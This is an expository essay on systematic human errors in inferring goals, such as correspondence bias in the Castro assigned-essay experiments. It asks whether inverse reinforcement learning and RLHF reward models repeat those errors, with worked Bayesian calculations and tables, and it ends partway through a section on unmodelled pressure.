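# Systematic human errors in inferring other people's goals, and whether machine value inference repeats them

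## How goals are inferred from behaviour, and what counts as an error

Goal inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing, and psychologists have found that they make systematic errors. They assume that behaviour reflects a person's attitudes even when someone else ordered it, a tendency known as correspondence bias. They also expect others to choose more rationally than people actually do, assume that others know what they themselves know, and treat side effects as intended. For about twenty-five years, computer scientists have been building systems that infer goals from behaviour, so that machines can learn what people value without anyone having to write it down. The term "value learner" covers any such system. If a value learner shared the human errors, those errors would be hard to detect because its conclusions would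 look right to the people checking them.

A woman who walks home from her office by a longer road than usual may want something from the shop on that road. She may only want to get home, but wrongly believe that her usual street is closed. She may have missed her turning while looking at her phone. Or the street may really be closed, in which case we learn almost nothing about her from the detour. A goal, a belief, a lapse of ability or a constraint could each explain the same walk, and so could a mixture of them, such as a mild wish for bread on an evening when roadworks made the shop convenient. Psychologists roughly divide such causes into disposition, which covers lasting features of the person such as tastes, attitudes and goals, and situation, which covers anything outside the person that makes an action more or less likely.

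Watching an action more closely does not always reveal the person's goal. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies will suspect a mistake, but that knowledge does not come from the action.

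### Inverse planning

Bayes' rule states how the action and the prior knowledge combine:

P(goal | action, situation) ∝ P(action | goal, situation) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the action. P(action | goal, situation) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way in this situation. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of the products to get the posterior, the probability of each goal given the action. The likelihood must come from a model of how people choose. Researchers call the method inverse planning because the observer runs that model backwards, from actions to goals.

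Suppose the woman shops on one evening in five, so the prior is 0.2 for groceries and 0.8 for going straight home. Suppose she takes the long road 90% of the time when she wants groceries and 10% of the time when she does not. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for groceries and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for going straight home, so the posterior for groceries is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. If the usual street is closed, everyone takes the long road whatever they want, so both likelihoods become 1 and the posterior is the same as the prior, 0.2. A neighbour who doesn't know about the closure will still put the probability at 0.69.

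Seeing the same choice again makes the inference more certain. Suppose she either has a standing errand or has none, and she takes the long road on two evenings when the street is open. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.2 × 0.81 for an errand and 0.8 × 0.01 for no errand, so the posterior probability of an errand rises to 0.95.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's judgements follow such a model. Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move around walls in a small grid towards a goal. In the first experiment, the film paused partway and 16 people rated how likely each of three marked goals was, across 99 displays. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had been pursuing at an earlier point, across 95 displays. In the third, 23 people saw up to four completed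 paths and rated which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place.

The researchers compared these ratings with inverse planning models, which assume the alien is more likely to take shorter routes. One model allowed a single fixed goal, another a goal that could change on the way, and a third a final goal with a possible stop before it. The researchers also compared the ratings with a much simpler rule, under which the goal is whatever the alien has just stepped towards. The table gives the correlation of each model and the rule with people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

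| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Goal with a stop | Last move only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal partway | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The 0.97 is less impressive given that the last-move rule, which involves no planning, reached 0.96. All the models gave similar answers on most displays. The trials that distinguished them had a gap in the wall. An alien that walks around the wall when it could have gone through the gap is probably not heading for the goal that the gap leads to. In some of these trials, the alien's latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, and the last-move rule gave them nearly equal ratings. Participants rated A almost twice as likely as B because the alien had gone around the wall. They were considering a route that the alien could have taken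 but didn't, as inverse planning requires.

The goal model that best matched people's ratings changed from one experiment to the next, perhaps because participants picked the kind of goal that suited what they saw. Baker and colleagues also checked which model best explained the alien's movements without using the human ratings, and in each experiment it was the same model. This helps answer the objection that changing models gives the theory room to fit anything. Mazes are still a favourable test, because people are good at taking short paths and a model of near-rational movement is about right there. The experiments do not settle whether people reason as well about essays written to order, or about gambles.

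### The machine versions

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a computer infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function is a numerical score over outcomes or actions that represents what the agent wants. They identified degeneracy as a central difficulty, meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, any behaviour is optimal if everything scores zero. To choose among these functions, they proposed heuristics that favour those under which the observed behaviour scores furthest above the alternatives.

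Real demonstrators, the people whose behaviour the machine observes, are not optimal. The field therefore moved to a noisier picture of choice, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recounts in its short history of reward learning. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the standard form, the Boltzmann choice model. When a person picks option c from a set C, and r is the reward function,

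P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

The probability that a person chooses an option rises exponentially with its reward, so mistakes are random, and those that lose a lot of reward are rare. The number β sets how consistent the person is. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β approaches infinity the person always chooses the best one. Jeon and colleagues justify this formula as the one that makes the fewest assumptions about how people choose, beyond assuming that their average reward is within a given distance of the best possible.

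The 10% and 90% in the walking example fit this model. Suppose the short road is worth 2.2 units more than the long one to someone who only wants to get home, and the long road is worth 2.2 units more to someone who wants groceries. With β = 1, each takes the less suitable road about one time in ten. After seeing one detour, an observer who assumes β = 2 puts the probability that she wanted groceries at 0.95, compared with 0.69 at β = 1. The probability is 0.43 at β = 0.5, and at β = 0 it stays at 0.2 because the detour carries no information. How much a single action reveals therefore depends on how consistent the observer assumes people are, which can't be determined from that action alone.

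The set of options, C, matters as much. Nobody lists the options in a demonstration, so the value learner has to assume them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference about reward. A machine that counts a closed street among the woman's options is in the same position as the uninformed neighbour.

A comparison avoids part of this trouble by showing a person exactly two things. Developers of language models collect such comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two answers, developers train a preference model, also called a reward model, to predict those choices, and they then adjust the language model to score well on it. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂,

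P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scale of r. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each option a probability of one half, and a gap of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring option about 0.9. Training adjusts r to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the resulting r approximates human preferences, while the true reward stays unobserved.

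Each of these methods makes assumptions about the person whose goals are being inferred. Ng and Russell's formulation assumes that the demonstrator knows what she wants and succeeds in getting it. The Boltzmann version allows her to make mistakes, but assumes that they are unbiased except that more serious ones are rarer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann formula also doesn't model how she learns or explores. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single quality score, the same for every rater, which raters perceive with some noise.

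Real raters violate that last theory in reasonable ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes circular preferences, with A over B, B over C and C over A, that arise because a different feature dominates each comparison. No assignment of scores can reproduce these preferences. Raters also differ from one another, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify which kinds of rater a dataset contains.

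### Three standards for calling an inference wrong

The neighbour who had not heard about the closed street thought the woman was probably out for groceries. If she only wanted to get home, he was wrong, but he reasoned perfectly from what he knew, and most people in his place would have said the same. Whether he made an error depends on the standard, and three are in use.

One standard for judging an inference is whether it matches what the person in fact wanted. This standard matters most to the person, but it is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe a goal directly. Funder (1987), in *Errors and Mistakes*, proposed checking instead whether judges agree with one another and whether their judgements predict behaviour. Agreement is the weaker evidence, since judges who share a bias will agree. Funder's larger complaint was that psychologists had stopped measuring accuracy altogether.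 He used "mistake" for a wrong judgement about a real person and "error" for a laboratory judgement that departs from a model of how to judge, so an error need not imply a mistake. Vision researchers generally treat optical illusions as by-products of mechanisms that work well in ordinary life, and Funder thought psychologists should presume the same of errors in social judgement until somebody tested it.

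Another standard compares the human judge with an ideal observer, who has the same information and applies Bayes' rule to it correctly. By this standard, the neighbour makes no error, but someone who knows that the street is closed and still says 0.69 does, even if the woman happened to want groceries that evening.

The verdict is only as good as the assumptions built into the ideal observer, as Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, show with a museum visitor who puts $5 in a donation jar. They treat the pressure of the situation, s, and the visitor's disposition, d, as adding up:

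log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

where a is the probability of donating. With nobody watching, s is 0, and a visitor with d = 1 donates 73% of the time. A watchful docent with s = 1.5 raises that to 92%. Suppose, to extend the example, that half of all visitors have d = 1 and the other half, less generous, have d = −1. A donation with no docent in the room makes it 73% likely that the visitor is one of the generous half. With the docent there, the figure is 60%. The docent weakens the evidence without destroying it, because some visitors would keep their money even under her eye. If the docent's stare compelled everyone to pay, the right answer would be 50%, and an observer who said 60% would be reading generosity into a forced act. The same answer is correct under one assumption about docents and biased under the other. Walker and colleagues argue that classic studies of correspondence bias used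 the compelling kind of docent as their benchmark.

Whether a judgement counts as an error can therefore depend on whether it is compared with the truth or with an ideal observer. An observer who applies Bayes' rule flawlessly to a false model of how people choose will be consistent but wrong. Jennings, in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, finds strong evidence that people's judgements in these studies are externally invalid, but finds it much less clear whether they are inconsistent with the judges' own assumptions.

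Finally, one can ask whether an inference matches what people would infer. This is a natural test for a machine, though not for a person, and a preference model that predicts its raters perfectly passes it by construction. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can pass this test and still misjudge how people choose. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, inferred people's preferences from their choices, and its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. When the researchers had it reason step by step and predict which gambles people would take, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the highest average payoff. People's actual choices correlate with that rule at only 0.48.

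### Three routes to the same error

A machine can acquire human errors in inferring goals, even though it has no upbringing or social life to give it human habits of judgement. The errors can come from a false assumption in its model of how people choose, from labels provided by people who err, or from imitating human writing.

A false assumption about how behaviour arises is a case of misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and the real process. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, note that IRL methods typically treat the demonstrator as optimal or Boltzmann-rational. People depart from both in systematic ways, so such a method can mistake a habitual error for a preference. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do even when their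 reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from their behaviour. This error can occur without a human judge, because it comes from the designer's theory of behaviour. It resembles a human error when people hold the same theory.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The Bradley–Terry model has no term for whether the rater was fooled. If three in four raters prefer the confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, training sets the gap between the two scores at ln 3, or about 1.1, in favour of the wrong answer, which gives a predicted probability of 0.75. Ten times as many labels from the same population would estimate that gap more precisely but would not correct it, because a large dataset averages out random slips but not a shared bias.

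In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to fixing the rationality parameter β at one value for all comparisons, which treats every departure from the true preference as the same kind of noise. They use a language model to estimate how likely it is that a cognitive bias affected each choice, and lower β for the suspect choices so that they count for less. This made the trained models less likely to pick biased answers, even when the researchers had marked the biased answer as preferred in three quarters of the pairs. The language model must be able to recognise the bias, though in their tests it did not have to do so perfectly.

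Imitation of human writing matters when the value learner is a language model reasoning about what somebody wants. Novels, news reports and advice columns are full of people explaining other people's behaviour, and a model trained to continue such text can pick up these explanations along with any errors in them. Liu and colleagues also suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that editing may distort what a model learns. Writers and editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books, articles and blog posts, so a model trained on such text may come to expect people to be more logical than they are.

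All three sources of error can affect a single system. A chatbot learns from human text, and its developers then train it against a preference model that combines raters' labels with the Bradley–Terry assumption. When such a chatbot misreads someone's goal in a recognisably human way, the source of the error is not clear from the misreading alone. Changing the choice model would not remove a habit learned from novels, and retraining the raters would not correct a false list of options.

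## The assigned essay: inferring attitudes from constrained behaviour

Most of the evidence for correspondence bias comes from experiments in which participants read an essay or hear a speech, learn that someone else chose which side the writer would take, and then estimate what the writer really believes. The writer might have produced the same essay whatever she believed, but participants usually conclude that she believes some of it.

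### The Castro experiments

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, set the pattern for these studies. They gave 51 psychology students at Duke University an essay of about 200 words that either defended or attacked Castro's Cuba, presented as an exam answer by an undergraduate at another university. The students also saw the exam question, which either told the writer which side to take or left the choice open. They then answered ten attitude items as they thought the writer would truly answer them. Total scores could range from 10 (strongest opposition to Castro) to 70 (strongest support).

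The researchers came across the bias while testing a theory that an opinion reveals most about a person when it is unusual and freely expressed. Most of the students opposed Castro, so the theory predicted that whether the writer had been free to choose a side would matter a great deal for the pro-Castro essay and much less for the anti-Castro one.

| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
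|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Instructor assigned the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

The students partly allowed for the assignment. Dividing 21.23 by 42.24 gives a constrained-to-free ratio of about 0.50. The ratio would be 0 if the direction of an assigned essay made no difference to their estimates, and 1 if it counted as much as the direction of a freely chosen one. A value learner whose model did not include the assignment would also produce a ratio of 1.

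Only ten students read the assigned pro-Castro essay, and their estimates differed widely, with a variance of 147.65 compared with at most 18 in each of the other three groups. Jones and Harris thought that some of these students had discounted the essay almost entirely and that others had given its content more weight than its context. The group's ratio of 0.50 may therefore not describe any individual student well.

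Some of the students might have overlooked the exam question, or doubted that an instructor would set it. In a second experiment, with 97 students, the researchers described the essay as a draft speech for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they reject. They also had some of the students write an essay on an assigned side before reading anyone else's, to learn how it felt. Writing an essay first made no systematic difference. Students who read the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at 2.08 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had clearly noticed the assignment. The ratio was 0.51.

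The students might also have been responding to the writer's skill at inventing arguments, since someone who can easily think of reasons to admire Castro may well admire him. For the third experiment, the researchers changed the topic to racial segregation and used recorded speeches in which an experimenter handed the speaker a list of ready-made arguments for both sides. The 121 students whose answers counted still inferred an attitude from the assigned speeches, with a ratio of 0.57 when the speaker was a Northerner and 0.49 when he was a Southerner. They also inferred the speaker's views on matters the speech never raised, such as the rights of trade unions, which suggests that they were attributing a general political outlook to him and not just repeating what they had heard.

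These experiments make inattention and the particular essays or topic unlikely explanations. However, the speaker still had some freedom, because he could have refused the task and he chose which arguments to use and how to put them. Jones and Harris acknowledged this, and said they would have expected no inference if the speaker had merely read out a script under strong pressure. They still concluded that observers treat such performances as more informative than a rational analysis would suggest.

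The second experiment also included speeches that argued both sides. Debaters told to attack Castro received an average rating of 23.74 if they obeyed and about 40 if they equivocated. Debaters told to defend him received 41.33 if they obeyed and 33 if they equivocated. Students evidently understood that a half-hearted speech can reveal the opposite view. The researchers were more struck by how little the students inferred from equivocation, since a debater who resisted an order to attack Castro seemed no fonder of him than one who had obediently praised him.

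The basic result holds up in much larger samples. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated tests of 28 published psychological findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The median effect size fell from 0.60 to 0.15, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In the assigned-essay test, 7,197 participants read a student's essay for or against the death penalty and then learned that the student had not chosen the side. They rated the student's own attitude from 1 to 15, with higher scores meaning more support for the death penalty. The average rating was 10.98 after the essay for it and 4.45 after the essay against it, a d of 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.76 to 1.87).

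This study repeated a 2002 experiment by Miyamoto and Kitayama in which every essay was assigned. It had no comparison group of freely chosen essays, so it provides no constrained-to-free ratio. It establishes that people infer a writer's attitude from an assigned essay, and that the inference is large, but it cannot show how much they discounted the essay for being assigned or whether they should have discounted it more.

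### Four mechanisms

By the 1990s, psychologists had offered many explanations of this result and agreed on none of them. In *The Correspondence Bias*, Gilbert and Malone (1995) argued that a mistake at any of several steps can produce the bias. To judge a person under pressure correctly, an observer has to notice the situation, know how people usually behave in it, and see accurately what this person did. The observer should then infer a disposition only if the behaviour goes beyond what the situation would lead anyone to do.

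One mechanism is observers' lack of awareness of the situation a person is in. In a 1977 experiment by Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, people drew the role of quizmaster or contestant at random. The quizmasters wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge, so the contestants missed many of them, and observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter. Gilbert and Malone compare the contestants' disadvantage to an invisible jail. An observer also has to know how the situation looks to the person in it. A senator who defends abortion rights before a feminist audience may only be courting votes, but that explanation fails if she mistakenly thinks she is addressing a convention of Catholic priests.

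Observers may also know about a constraint but misjudge its strength, which Gilbert and Malone call unrealistic expectations. When Steven Sherman asked students in 1980 whether they would agree to write an essay against their own views, nearly three quarters predicted that they would refuse. When experimenters actually make such requests, most people comply. This mechanism is the fundamental attribution error as Lee Ross defined it in 1977, the tendency to underestimate how much situations influence behaviour.

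People who underrate a situation's influence can read too little into behaviour as well as too much. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, an experimenter ordered people to give someone what they believed were intense electric shocks. Observers underestimate how many obeyed, so they see something distinctive in those who did. By the same reasoning, they will see nothing distinctive in the few who refused, although refusal was less common and was stronger evidence of what a person was like.

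The third mechanism, inflated categorisation, arises because knowledge of a situation can change what an observer sees. In a 1976 experiment by Snyder and Frankel, participants watched a silent film of a woman being interviewed. Some believed that the topic was sex and others that it was politics. Among participants who learned the topic after the film, those who believed it was sex made allowance for it and judged her a less anxious person than those who believed it was politics. Among participants who learned the topic beforehand, those who believed it was sex judged her a more anxious person. They apparently expected her to be nervous, and so saw more nervousness in her ambiguous movements than was there. They attributed the nervousness that the topic didn't explain to her personality.

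The last mechanism is incomplete correction. According to Gilbert and Malone, people infer a disposition quickly and with little effort, then adjust that inference for the situation, which takes attention. In a 1988 experiment by Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, participants watched a nervous woman in a conversation they could not hear, while subtitles gave the topics. Undistracted participants judged her less anxious by nature when she was discussing her sexual fantasies than when the topic was her hobbies. Participants who were memorising words at the same time judged her equally anxious in both cases. The result was the same when the words they had to memorise were the topics themselves, so they failed to use relevant information that they had in mind.

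The students in the Castro study knew the essays were assigned, so lack of awareness cannot explain the results. They might have expected too many writers to refuse, or they might have first taken the essay as the writer's own view and then adjusted too little for the assignment. Telling students how many people comply would help with the first problem, but it would not help someone who was too busy to make the adjustment.

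In everyday life, an observer who makes no adjustment for the situation will sometimes be right. Banks expect their staff to dress conservatively and think about money, but people already inclined to do so are also more likely to become bankers. An observer who attributed a banker's caution entirely to the job would miss this. Gilbert and Malone point out that discounting is valid only if situations and dispositions are independent causes. Experimenters ensure this by assigning situations at random, but outside the laboratory people often choose the situations that constrain them.

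### How much discounting is correct

The classic rule in this field was that if the situation is strong enough to explain an action, the observer should infer nothing about the person. In 1995, Morris and Larrick used probability theory to work out when that rule holds. Walker and colleagues build on their analysis and report that the rule holds only if the situation would produce the action every time.

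Suppose three students in ten support Castro, and all of these supporters would write a pro-Castro essay if an instructor told them to. If all the other students would write it too, the essay provides no evidence of its author's attitude, and the probability that the author supports Castro stays at 0.30. If only 85% of the others would write it, the probability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85), or about 0.34, because some of the non-supporters would have refused to write it.

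Morris and Larrick also repeated the Castro experiment and asked participants for the probabilities they were assuming. On average, participants expected 85% of people to comply with the instruction, and their conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own assumptions. Those assumptions may have been wrong, but the consistency is evidence against the idea that participants reasoned badly from them.

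In the example, each student either supports Castro or does not. The museum model of Walker and colleagues, in which the log-odds of donating equal s + d, lets attitudes and pressures vary in strength. Here visitors' generosity, d, follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of all visitors donate when nothing pushes them either way. After seeing a donation, the ideal observer's best estimate of the visitor's generosity is

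E(d | donation, s) = ∫ d p(d) a(s + d) dd / ∫ p(d) a(s + d) dd

where p(d) is the bell curve and a(s + d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d))) is the probability of donating. The formula averages generosity over all visitors, and gives each visitor a weight equal to the chance that she would donate.

| Situation | s | Visitors who donate | Average generosity of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donation jar is missing | −3 | 7% | 0.86 |
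| No pressure either way | 0 | 50% | 0.41 |
| A docent pleads for the museum | 3 | 93% | 0.06 |

Walker and colleagues report 0.75, 0.39 and 0.08 for these three cases, but numerical integration of their formula gives the values in the table, which follow the same pattern. A donation in front of the pleading docent is almost no evidence of generosity, because nearly everyone makes one. A refusal is much more informative. Visitors who keep their money in front of her have an average generosity of −0.86, which is as far below the mean as the average for people who donate without a jar is above it.

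For the Castro essays, the ideal-observer model assumes that attitudes have a standard deviation of 2.5 and that an assignment has a strength of 2, enough to make 88% of neutral writers comply. On the scale from 10 to 70, an ideal observer should then rate writers who chose their side at about 60 if the essay is pro-Castro and 20 if it is anti-Castro, and writers who were assigned a side at about 52 and 28. The gap between the two ratings for assigned essays is 0.61 times the gap for freely chosen ones. In the first experiment the students' ratio was 0.50, so they discounted the assigned essays slightly more than the ideal observer would.

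The benchmark depends heavily on the strength of the assignment, and Walker and colleagues chose a value for it that seemed plausible. They say they are explaining the pattern of the results, not fitting the exact numbers. The next table keeps their spread of attitudes, centred on neutral, and changes only the strength.

| Strength of the assignment | Neutral writers who comply | All writers who comply | Correct ratio |
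|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 63% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 0.61 |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 0.43 |
| 4 | 98% | 90% | 0.28 |

The ratio is well above zero even at high rates of compliance, because the people who refuse are mostly the ones who hate the assigned position, and removing them noticeably raises the average attitude of those who remain. The simple example with supporters and opponents leaves this effect out, since every opponent in it is equally likely to refuse. 85% compliance can therefore justify almost complete discounting in the simple example and a ratio of about 0.4 in this model. Some inference is correct whenever refusal is possible, but the right amount also depends on how attitudes are distributed.

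A ratio of 0.50 corresponds to a belief that about 80% of all writers would comply. Walker and colleagues cite Sherman's 1980 study, in which about 67% of students wrote an essay supporting a controversial school policy when told to. If the same proportion held for the Castro essays, the correct ratio would be about 0.74, and the students judging them would have been far too ready to discount what the essays said.

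Sherman's result probably does not apply here, because those students were responding to an experimenter's request, whereas a student who refuses an exam question loses marks, and a debater who refuses to argue a side lets down the team. Jones and Harris thought it fair to assume that each of their participants would have agreed to express false opinions in such circumstances. If 98% or 99% of students would have done so, a ratio of 0.50 was too high. Nobody measured compliance in the situations that the essays described, so we cannot tell from the classic results whether there was an error or how large it was.

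It is also uncertain how many people observers expect to comply. Morris and Larrick's participants expected 85% of people to comply, but only about a quarter of the students in Sherman's study who made predictions thought they would comply themselves. An observer who applied that lower figure to other people would misjudge the situation and make a real error, even with faultless reasoning. Walker and colleagues accept that people may misjudge particular constraints in this way. They also mention the possibility that observers believe the assignment compels everyone but fail to apply that belief when they infer attitudes. They prefer their own account because it requires one reasonable assumption instead of two mistakes. The low ratings of the debater's freedom do not settle which account is right, since a person can have very little choice and still be able to refuse.

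Evidence from weak essays is more favourable to the observers. In a 1971 study by Jones and three co-authors, participants read strong or weak essays for or against the legalisation of marijuana. When the writer had chosen the side, the more strongly an essay supported legalisation, the more participants thought its writer did. When someone else had assigned the side, participants thought that a person who argued feebly against legalisation was more in favour of it than a person who argued feebly for it, so they cannot have been taking the essays at face value. The ideal observer reaches the same conclusion about the writers, because even a neutral person should write a fairly strong essay when instructed to, and a weak one suggests reluctance.

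### The mirror-image result

If people generally tended to overlook situations, they should not see situational pressure where a known attitude already explains the behaviour. In 1982, George Quattrone tested this by reversing the essay experiment. He told participants what the writer believed and asked how much pressure the experimental setting had put on the writer. Some participants learned that the writer of an essay on legalising marijuana had no opinion beforehand, and others that the writer already agreed with the essay. They rated the pressure on a scale from −15 (towards opposing legalisation) to 15 (towards favouring it).

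Participants inferred more pressure when the writer had started out neutral, but they also inferred some when the writer had agreed all along. This is the reverse of correspondence bias, because participants apparently attributed too much to the situation. In the model of Walker and colleagues, both results follow from the same equation. A known attitude makes an essay likely but not certain, so the essay is still weak evidence of another influence in the same direction. The equation treats s and d the same way, apart from which one the observer already knows.

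Quattrone's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always favour dispositions over situations. It is less useful for deciding whether people are rational, because incomplete correction predicts it as well. Gilbert and Malone describe a 1993 experiment by Krull in which observers tried to judge how stressful a conversation topic was, rather than how anxious the speaker was. They started with the situation and, when distracted, failed to allow for the speaker's personality. People may begin with whatever the experimenter asks about and adjust too little for everything else. Both this habit and ideal reasoning would produce the Castro result and its mirror image.

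Distraction does separate the two accounts. An ideal observer with the same information always gives the same answer, but people who were memorising the topics of a conversation reached a different conclusion than people who were not, so at least one group must have been wrong. Walker and colleagues leave such studies out of their analysis, on the grounds that the studies assume the bias and examine the process behind it. The studies still show that discounting takes effort and can fail, but not that undistracted people discount too little.

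### When the right correction is known

The argument over essays continues because nobody knows exactly how much an instruction adds to a person's apparent support for Castro. *Inflated Applicants* (Swift, Moore and colleagues, 2013) points out the same problem in the quiz experiment. If a contestant fails several easy questions, an observer has some reason to think that this quizmaster knows more than this contestant, even if quizmasters on average know no more than contestants. To allow correctly for the quizmaster's advantage, the observer would need to know how the average contestant did. The researchers therefore chose tasks that showed participants both the performance and the size of the advantage.

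In one study, 23 admissions staff at a selective university each considered nine fictional applicants to a business school. The applicants came from colleges of similar quality that graded differently, with average grades of 2.4, 3.0 or 3.6. Each applicant's own average was 0.3 above the college average, equal to it, or 0.3 below. The staff saw both averages and a sentence stating the difference, so they could adjust for the college's grading without doing any arithmetic.

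They selected 72% of the applicants from the lenient colleges and 12% of those from the strict ones. Applicants who were below average at a lenient college were selected slightly more often than those who were above average at a strict one (30% compared with 26%). Better relative performance also raised the selection rate, from 12% to 70%, but it did so with a difference of 0.6 grade points, while the difference in leniency was 1.2 points. Per grade point, leniency therefore had about half as much effect as real achievement, when it should have had none.

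A second study produced a much smaller error. In it, 129 executives with an average of 18 years' work experience rated airport managers for promotion. They knew each airport's record before and after the manager took over. Half of the airports had historically sent off about 85% of flights on time and the others about 70%. Managers whose results were exactly average for their airport received 4.79 out of 7 for performance at the easy airports and 4.25 at the difficult ones. A percentage point of inherited punctuality raised a manager's rating only about a seventh as much as a point the manager had added. The executives made most of the necessary correction for the airports' difficulty, even though they had to repeat it for twelve candidates.

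Both studies leave some room for other explanations. Admissions staff know that real universities with higher grades are often better, and may have found this hard to ignore even though they were told to. Raising punctuality from 85% to 90% may be a greater achievement than raising it from 70% to 75%. In a third study, Swift and colleagues removed these complications by making the leniency of the scoring random and telling participants so. Six contestants had guessed people's weights from photographs. A guess counted as correct if it was within 30 pounds for three contestants, picked at random, and within 4 pounds for the other three. Participants saw every guess and the true weight, then chose the three contestants they thought would do best in another round with one standard for everyone. Each correct answer by a chosen contestant earned the participant a ticket in a $50 lottery.

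Of the 156 participants in the analysis, 82% picked more of the leniently graded contestants than of the strictly graded ones. No hidden information justified this preference, so it is an error by the standard of the ideal observer. The error made little difference to the scores. The contestants that participants picked averaged 3.56 correct answers out of 10 in the next round, compared with 3.67 for the three most accurate contestants. Finding the most accurate ones meant checking 60 guesses, and the task paid 50 cents plus the lottery tickets. Swift and colleagues accept that people with more time and motivation might have done better.

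The researchers also looked at real admissions decisions by four American business schools. Applicants from universities with high average grades were more likely to be admitted, even after the researchers accounted for test scores, interviews and a published ranking of university quality. In some versions of the analysis, which did not account for differences between the schools and between years, this advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The ranking is also an imperfect measure of quality, so part of the advantage may have been deserved. The weight-guessing study gives much firmer evidence of a mistake.

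All of this work concerns judgements of ability rather than goals. A generous grading standard adds a known amount to a score, which an observer can subtract. An order to praise Castro changes what a person has reason to do, and people with different attitudes respond to it differently, so the observer has no fixed amount to subtract. Someone who fails to correct for generous grading might therefore still judge a writer's attitude from an assigned essay well. But the studies do rule out the general defence that people correct properly whenever they have the necessary information.

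People reliably tend to infer attitudes from constrained behaviour, and there is good evidence that they sometimes correct too little for the constraint, especially when they are distracted or respond to a headline score. The assigned essay alone does not prove that they are wrong about attitudes, and Quattrone's result is evidence against a universal tendency to underrate situations. To show that someone has misread an assigned essay, a researcher would need to know how many people would have refused to write it and how their attitudes differed from everyone else's.

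## What a value learner concludes from constraints it does not model

The students in the Castro experiments knew that someone had assigned the essay, and they partly allowed for it. An IRL learner allows for a constraint only if the designer included it in the model of the environment. Bayes' rule then discounts the behaviour as evidence of the person's goals by exactly the amount the model implies. Otherwise, the learner treats the behaviour as freely chosen.

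### A missing pressure

We can calculate the size of the error with the log-odds model from the museum example, log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d. If an employer presses someone with no leaning either way (d = 0) to praise a policy, and the pressure has strength 2 (s = 2), she complies 88% of the time. A learner with no term for pressure fits log(a / (1 − a)) = d to the same behaviour. If she complies on 88 of 100 occasions, it estimates her disposition at ln(88/12), or 1.99, and so attributes the whole effect of the pressure to her own enthusiasm.

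More data makes the learner more confident of this. The standard error of the estimate is 1/√(n a(1 − a)), where n is the number of occasions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 2.6 after 100 occasions and from 1.94 to 2.06 after 10,000, and neither interval contains the true value, 0.

A learner can also include the pressure but get its strength wrong. If it assumes a strength of ŝ, its estimate settles at d + s − ŝ. The table shows the results for the same woman, and how often the learner would expect her to praise the policy if nobody pressed her (the true figure is 50%).

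| Strength the learner assumes | Disposition it infers | Praise it expects without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pressure omitted) | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 (correct) | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% |

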